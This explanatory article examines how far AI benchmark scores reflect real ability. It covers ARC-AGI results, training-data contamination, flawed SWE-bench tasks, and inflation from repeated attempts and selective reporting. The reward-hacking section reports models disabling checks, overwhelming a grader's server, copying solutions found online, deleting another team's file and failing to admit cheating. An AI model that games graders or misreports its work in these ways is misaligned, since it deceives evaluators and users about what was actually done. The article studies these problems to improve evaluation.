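François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test the ability to learn something new separately from the knowledge a model already has. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret, so memorising old answers should be little help.

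For several years the puzzles were much easier for people than for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of version 1. The best score in a public contest in 2024 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), which runs the tests. That December OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, using enormous computing power. But by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on version 1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

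Version 2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles, though at least two members of the public solved each one. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and in December a contest system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest systems must run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use the largest commercial models.

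*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which scored 87.22% on version 2's public leaderboard. Several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids, then another agent inspects the solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive alone. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard after training from scratch. A system can evidently solve many of these puzzles without being a capable general model.

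ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim, and reach it without wasting moves, because the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that a common failure was to understand what a single action did but misunderstand the game as a whole. In July, Opus 5 reached 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

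Scores on version 3 now depend on how much information the model can retain. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses a "provider adapter", software from the model's developer that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%.

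The adapter scores are legitimate evidence of ability. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use and rejects software built for the benchmark, as The Decoder reports, and the adapter meets that standard. Detailed results for an earlier model, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, suggest that forgetting caused most of the shortfall. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, but 62.7% without it at the highest. The adapter lets the model keep its train of thought between moves, as people do. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to rely on its own notes.

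With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median among the people who completed it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this describes people collectively, so a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. According to a passage quoted by Lemmy forum user brianpeiris, ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered using it only if at least two finished it.

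ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. The next version of the benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas.

### How long the tests lasted

| Test | Introduced | High scores | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 1950 | Passed in 2025 | 75 years |
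| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 87.5% in December 2024 | About 5 years |
| MMLU | 2020 | Close to 90% by 2024 | 3 to 4 years |
| GPQA | 2023 | Above 90% on a subset by late 2025 | About 2 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 80.2% on a revised subset in late 2026 | Not saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 90.4% by July 2026 | 16 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% with the adapter, 81.2% without, by December 2026 | 9 months with the adapter |

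The lifetimes of these tests have become much shorter, but they are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. For most of the Turing test's 75 years, no machine had a realistic chance of passing. Designers of recent tests look for tasks just beyond current models, so models would pass them quickly even if progress were steady. Developers also work hard on the benchmarks that attract the most attention.

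Models' success on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss because it contradicted the designers' prediction. They thought models might eventually finish the games but would need many more actions than people, since efficient learning seemed to be a lasting human advantage. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. A very low score on a new test is therefore weak evidence that models will still fail it a year later, even when the designers have a plausible theory of why they would.

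## How much of a score can be memorisation?

Many of the exams that language models have passed were online for years before the models took them. Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data, can raise a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Outsiders usually have to estimate the size of this effect because few developers publish their training data.

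### How test material gets into training data

Contamination is often accidental. Researchers publish benchmarks on the web, other people copy them, and developers collect the copies with the rest of their training data. Olmo 3's developers, unusually, release its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of that data. One dataset contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since fixed the error.

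Developers try to filter out such copies, for example by deleting any training document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question, but this misses reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that pose the same problem in different words, so a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the reworded duplicates.

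Answers also spread through blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*). Benchmarks made from real software projects are especially exposed because the code that fixed each bug is public, as are the programmers' discussion of it and the release notes that announced it. Model developers have good reasons to train on all of these.

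### How exposure helps without word-for-word recall

A model can benefit from a leaked test without being able to recite any of it. A programmer who once skimmed a project's release notes may remember the name of a new setting but none of the code behind it. If a test accepts only that name, remembering it is enough to turn a fail into a pass.

Practice on near-identical questions also raises scores. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work something out to answer its next question, while the second may need little more than "muscle memory".

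Spiesberger and colleagues measured this effect with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. They trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the problems. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, which it had not been trained on. In a more realistic experiment, the 10,000 training examples included four reworked versions of each problem from one half. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than copies trained without the reworked versions.

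Some of this is real learning. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP exercises, its score on HumanEval, a different programming test, rose from 55% to 67%. They saw no such transfer on MuSR, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles they used for comparison, so a modest improvement might not have shown up.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models, each trained on data that included a known number of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more. Contamination can therefore exaggerate a larger model's advantage over a smaller one, even if both trained on the same data.

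### A simple model

Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of a test's questions and always gets those right, and that it answers the rest correctly at a rate *a*, its true ability. Then

observed score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

A model with a true ability of 0.5 that has memorised 30% of the questions scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The score alone cannot reveal *c*, because a model with an ability of 0.65 and no memorised questions would get the same result. A new test of equal difficulty separates them. If the model scores 0.5 on it, then *a* = 0.5, and

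*c* = (old score − new score) ÷ (1 − new score) = 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3.

Memorisation adds *c*(1 − *a*) to the score, so it helps weak models most. Memorising 30% of the questions adds 24 points for a model with an ability of 0.2 but only 3 points for one with an ability of 0.9. A strong model may therefore have memorised much of a test and still show almost no drop on a new one, because the memorisation added so little to its score.

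The estimate depends on the new test being equally hard. If it is 5 points harder, a model that scores 0.5 on the old test without any memorisation will score 0.45 on the new one, and the formula will wrongly give a memorised share of 9%. The MuSR result also shows that practice on one set of questions can raise scores on unseen questions in the same style, so scores on a new test that closely imitates the old one can be inflated too. Only a test of the same skill in a different style can detect this.

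### Searching the data and questioning the model

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. This requires access to the data and, like the filters, it misses reworded questions. Reddy and Karmakar instead searched the web for 513 questions from the MMLU exam. For 13.8% of them, the results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. But a given model may not have been trained on those questions, and may not have memorised them if it was.

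Multiple-choice tests allow a different check, in which the tester hides one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is right, and asks for the hidden text. The question doesn't determine the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that supplies it has probably seen the question before. Reddy and Karmakar flagged 72.5% of their MMLU questions with this check and a related one, averaged over six models. That figure is not a credible estimate of how much the models had memorised, because the researchers accepted half-matches and also flagged a question if the model could fill in one missing word, which a reader can often do from context. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly only 14.2% of the time.

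The hidden-option check is more informative when testers also run it on questions no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. Some of the new problems may still have had patterns that gave the hidden option away.

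Testers can also give a model the start of a question and see whether it produces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examines how reliable this test is. Earlier researchers had found that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 exactly when given the first 60% of the words. Anand ran the same test on seven other models, using recent problems from the AIME competition, most of which the models could not have seen. None of the models completed a problem exactly when given 60% of it. They did so 8.6% of the time when given 80%, largely because AIME problems tend to end with a short request that is easy to guess, such as "Find m+n".

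The completion test can also miss contamination. Anand examined two models that a developer had retrained from Qwen2.5-Math models. They could recite almost nothing beyond what unrelated models could, but may still have benefited from what the original models had seen. A model that completes long passages has almost certainly seen them, but a model that fails to complete them may have seen them too.

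Other methods look at the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a question, or at its internal activity. In *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), the probability methods do little better than chance in fair comparisons. Braun also tried to detect familiarity from internal activity, but the one result that seemed significant was no longer significant when the uncertainty was accounted for more fully.

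### Comparing old questions with new ones

GSM1k was the most careful early attempt to write a fresh equivalent of a test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, without help from AI, in the style of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. To check that the two sets matched, they showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so the new set was not harder.

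Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models' scores at the time fell very little, perhaps because their developers had filtered the training data more carefully or because the models were good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no drop, and Mistral probably didn't clean the data for that model alone.

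The models that had memorised the most could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K but still solved over half of them. By the formula above, it had memorised about an eighth of GSM8K.

Changing the details of existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's drop was negligible, but contamination is a plausible explanation for the other models' drops.

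The same researchers found a larger drop in scores, of up to 65%, when they added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. They concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. But this drop is weak evidence of memorisation, because the extra clause makes the problem harder and might also mislead a pupil who had never seen the original.

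If no one can write a matching set, testers can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. This requires only reliable dates, but newer questions may also differ in topic, style or difficulty. Braun describes earlier work in which a simple program could often tell old texts from new ones without using the model. New questions can also resemble older ones. The MathArena project found that problems similar to several from AIME 2025 were on the web before the contest.

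### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination involves SWE-bench, a programming test released in 2023. It gives a model a description of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code from before the problem was addressed. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests, which come from the project's own solution. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that engineers had checked. Companies routinely cited scores on it when announcing new models, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. That month OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting these scores.

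OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, making them extremely difficult or impossible to solve:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the original solution that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was nowhere in the task description, so most correct solutions failed.
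- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% rate applies only to those. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django, the project involved, may have added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, which suggests that it had learned from the release notes. Exposure during training explains 31 such successes much more easily than guessing does, although a model might occasionally guess a hidden name.

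OpenAI then had GPT-5, which could see the solutions, question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. All three gave away some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to recite details of the problem and its solution.

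Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so its report shows that the models had seen some of the test, but not how much this raised their scores.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by disguising the SWE-bench Verified tasks. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug, without changing how the programs behaved. The last column of the table applies the formula above, with the disguised tasks as the new test.

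| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Implied share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 18% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks with strong signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 25% |

These shares may be too high, because the disguise keeps the model from using useful knowledge as well as memorised answers. An engineer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it, yet that knowledge is valuable for fixing new bugs. On the disguised version of one Django task, the model reached the same solution but took 217 steps instead of 37.

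Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise simply made tasks harder by applying it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is only weak evidence that the disguise doesn't add difficulty, because the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks the model solved by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

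### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. In OpenAI's checks, no model could recite a complete solution from it. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cautions that the new tasks were also harder by design, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

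The day after OpenAI's announcement, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported problems with the new benchmark too, based on an audit of 100 of its tasks carried out with help from Claude. The most common fault was that tests barely checked whether the requested feature worked. In one task, the project's programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", then corrected it. The benchmark used tests from before the correction, so a model had to reproduce the error to pass.

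OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while experienced engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

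In October, researchers from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). Together, these made up two thirds of the original set, well above OpenAI's estimate of 30%, but many of the repairs only adjusted the grading software. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

Dan and colleagues also caught a leading model copying the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. Copying during a test is different from memorisation, and both differ from exploiting the grading.

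The new version prevents models from looking up solutions, but not from remembering them. The projects and their fixes were public before developers trained the models, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. The score of 99.4% therefore shows that the tasks are now solvable and no longer separate the best models. It does not show how well those models would handle an unfamiliar project.

### Keeping questions secret or new

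The obvious defence is to keep the questions private. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They still had to send the questions to companies such as OpenAI to test those companies' models, and trust them not to train on the questions. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could discover the faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public.

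An AI developer may have access to a benchmark's questions even when the public does not. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month, just after OpenAI announced o3, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had exclusive access to almost all of its questions. Many people complained about the lack of transparency, and Epoch AI apologised.

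Having access to the questions doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. But a developer that has seen a test can raise a model's score without training on the test itself, for example by choosing whichever version of the model does best on it or by buying practice material on the same topics. A promise not to train on the questions would therefore not be enough. A better safeguard is for the test's owner to withhold some questions from the developer and compare the model's score on those with its score on the rest.

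Test designers can also mark their files with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to keep those files out of the training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably been trained on a marked file. The filter works only if designers add the string before they publish the test and developers exclude the files that contain it. It also misses blog posts that discuss a question without copying the string. OpenAI recommends using canary strings and putting a password on test files.

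A third approach is to keep replacing the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) gives the example of LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources. However, a model tested in March and another tested in September may have answered different questions, so a higher score could mean an easier set. Models that have practised a particular style of question also have an advantage on new questions in that style.

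Good questions also cost more as models improve. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out that a question is useful only if it is close to the limit of what models can do, and that fewer and fewer experts can write such questions. They propose that independent bodies keep secret, regularly renewed sets of questions and publish the procedures for writing and grading them. Outsiders could then check the method without seeing the questions, but they couldn't check the answer key, where many of the errors in hard benchmarks have been.

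### What memorisation cannot explain

Memorised answers cannot raise a score on new questions, such as those of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Even on contaminated benchmarks, they explain only part of the score. DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 66.8% of the disguised SWE-bench tasks, in which the code had new names and a new layout. To get the whole result from memory, the model would have had to recognise the altered code and translate the remembered solutions to fit it.

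Using new questions doesn't rule out heavy practice on the same type of question. A model that has trained on thousands of olympiad problems may owe its medal partly to that training. Its ability is still real, as it is for a person who practises for years before winning a medal, but it is less certain that the model will do as well on mathematics that doesn't resemble an olympiad.

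## How else can a score rise without the ability it names?

New questions protect a test against memorised answers, but its scores can still mislead. An agent can satisfy the grader without doing the task. A tester can allow so many attempts that a model that rarely succeeds will almost certainly succeed at least once. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The scoring rule can also make steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

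### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. It is possible because an automatic grader checks something narrower than what the tester wants. For example, the tester may want a bug fixed, but the grader checks only whether the program passes certain tests.

In 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found examples in its own records. In one task, a model had to use a known software flaw to make a server stop responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with endless random data, and passed because the grader checked only whether the server was down. In a SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made one of the program's internal checks fail, but it disabled the check. o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with tricks of this kind.

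Agents running GPT-5 and o3 also found walkthroughs of hacking puzzles online during the test and copied the solutions. Unlike contamination of the training data, this can happen even when a test is newer than the model. Blocking internet access prevents most of this copying, but it doesn't fix a weak grader.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes agents that come across a loophole, such as a script used for scoring, while exploring their files as a normal part of a task. Training may make them more likely to use it, though the evidence here is only suggestive because it comes from one pair of models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a sibling model with extra training that rewarded successful answers, did so 13.9% of the time.

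Some models cheat far more often than others. The AI safety company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 that share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. It was 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These rates don't translate directly into inflated test scores, because Gray Swan also counts harmful shortcuts in ordinary work. For example, one agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

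The set-up also affects how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that passing the visible tests was enough for their work to be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated.

Attempts to cheat were far rarer on a benchmark designed to resist them. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports them in only 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. An agent gets 4 to 18 hours for each task, and a separate grader then scores the work on cases the agent has never seen.

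### Finding and rescoring the cheats

Evaluators usually have a second language model read the record of each run, then check by hand what it flags. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes such methods as underdeveloped. Because they miss cases, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating as minimums. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some of the institute's hacking tests, with no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable.

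Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating, described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI also reviews records by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but it would believe the same if it had missed some.

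Evaluators then have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success and 50% if it counts as failure. If the evaluators discard the runs with cheating, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. None of these clearly measures the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. The model that copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions usually could. METR (2026) considered none of its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because they depended so much on this choice.

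The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting whether the behaviour persists afterwards, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and what counted as an exploit.

Preventing cheating is better still. Before accepting a task, Cole and colleagues looked for weaknesses by giving agents the grader's source code and telling them to get a high score without doing the work. The finished grader runs outside the agent's workspace with its own clean copy of the checking code, and no attempt to tamper with it raised a score. In eight runs, agents did raise their scores by exploiting the task itself. Cole and colleagues changed those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

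### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 64 tries with a probability of about 96%.

That figure is fair if someone can easily tell which try succeeded. Lean can reject failed proofs automatically, so a mathematician who lets the model try 64 times will get a proof 96% of the time. A patient who asks for a diagnosis 64 times gets conflicting answers and no way to pick out the right one. The problem is worst on multiple-choice exams, where guessing at random among four options gives at least one right answer in eight tries about 90% of the time.

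Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of a checker's mistakes. Suppose a set of software tests wrongly accepts 2% of bad solutions. A model that cannot do the task would have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98^64) of passing at least once in 64 tries.

The formula can mislead when applied to an average. A model with an average score of 5% may have a 5% chance of solving each question, or it may always solve the same one question in twenty and never solve the rest. With 64 tries per question, its score would rise to about 96% in the first case but stay at 5% in the second.

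Cole and colleagues measured the effect by running each model eight times on each engineering task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6%, but its best run on each task averaged 68.3%. The seven strongest models gained 13.7 to 18.3 points this way. But identifying the best run required the hidden grader, which nobody would have in real use. When the researchers instead picked the run that did best on the visible cases, they kept only about half of the gain, averaged across models. In software tasks they kept about a third, because one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

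More attempts also use more computing power, which might help more in a single long run. In a randomised test on five tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had either one attempt with the full time limit or two attempts with half the limit each, and the attempt to submit was chosen by its results on the visible cases. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher.

A developer who reports the best of several tries should also report the single-try rate, the number of tries, their cost and how the best one was chosen. Which rate matters for safety depends on the danger. A criminal attacking a website may be able to try 64 times and will know at once when an attack works. In a laboratory, each attempt may take weeks and use up scarce materials, so the single-try rate is a better guide.

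### Selective reporting

A developer can also try many models and report the best one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. It let developers test unreleased models privately and keep the ratings of rejected versions secret. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

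The highest of several ratings is likely to be inflated because every rating is partly luck. Suppose random variation in the votes typically moves a rating by 10 points in either direction (a standard error of 10). If a developer submits 27 identical models, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the real site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

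LMArena, the site's operator, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly points out that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could choose to publish only the higher rating would benefit from that error.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain: about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The result also depends on how much the simulation assumes the versions differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Part of any gain may also be genuine, because a developer that tests several models may find one that people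 really prefer.

Under a policy from May 2025, if a developer privately tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena marks the released model's rating as provisional until that model has received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes are a good way to correct a lucky rating, but they don't show how many versions failed. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result and cap the number of private versions, for example at three. An ordinary benchmark gets no new votes, so a lucky score stands until someone runs the test again.

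### Training for the test

Singh and colleagues also trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the share of Chatbot Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, increased from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena ratings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained for one of the two tests. The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can double one score without a matching general improvement, but weaker evidence that the same would happen on the Arena.

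An agent can do something similar within a single task by fitting its work to the examples it has. In one OWE-Bench task, an agent writes a program that turns technical drawings into three-dimensional models of parts. The best program by Google's Gemini 4 Argon reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. In another task, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up MicroPython, which runs programs written in Python, but it sped up the practice programs instead.

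Across 21 tasks, the agents' work scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on visible ones. For Argon the gap was 35 points, and grading on the visible cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. Agents can overfit in this way without cheating, and they generally don't foresee it. On average they expected a gap of only 5.5 points.

Hidden cases are the obvious remedy, but they work best when they differ from the visible ones in the ways real use would. The average gap between the two sets was about 11 points when both came from the same source and about 24 when the designers had made them different. A test that draws all its cases from one source can therefore miss much of the problem.

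### Unequal budgets and scaffolds

A model can also lead a ranking because it had more time, more money or better software around it. Cole and colleagues tested six models with time limits from 1/128 of the full time to all of it, and which of two models was better at engineering depended on the limit. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

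A longer time limit can raise a score even when the model doesn't use the extra time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when it was told it had eight hours instead of four, although most of its eight-hour runs finished within four. With the shorter limit, it planned less work and often stopped after about an hour.

Comparing models by cost changes the order again. A full-length attempt cost about $105 with Fable, $235 with Astra and $1.37 with the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Scaffolds can matter just as much, as the ARC-AGI-3 adapter did. The fairest comparison runs every model in the same scaffold and reports its score at several budgets. A second run with each model's best scaffold shows how much the common one held it back.

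### Sudden jumps

Many tests give credit only if every step of an answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *q*^*n*. Small improvements in *q* then become large improvements in the score.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
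| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines them as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If such abilities are common, a dangerous one could appear without warning.

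Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that apparent jumps in ability came mostly from the scoring. GPT-3 models of increasing size seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when an answer counted only if every digit was right. When the researchers scored the same answers by how far each was from the correct string of digits, the improvement was smooth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitably harsh scoring rule.

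Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each digit right a quarter of the time will get all five digits of a sum right about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 sums, it will probably score zero and appear to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance when the test had many more questions.

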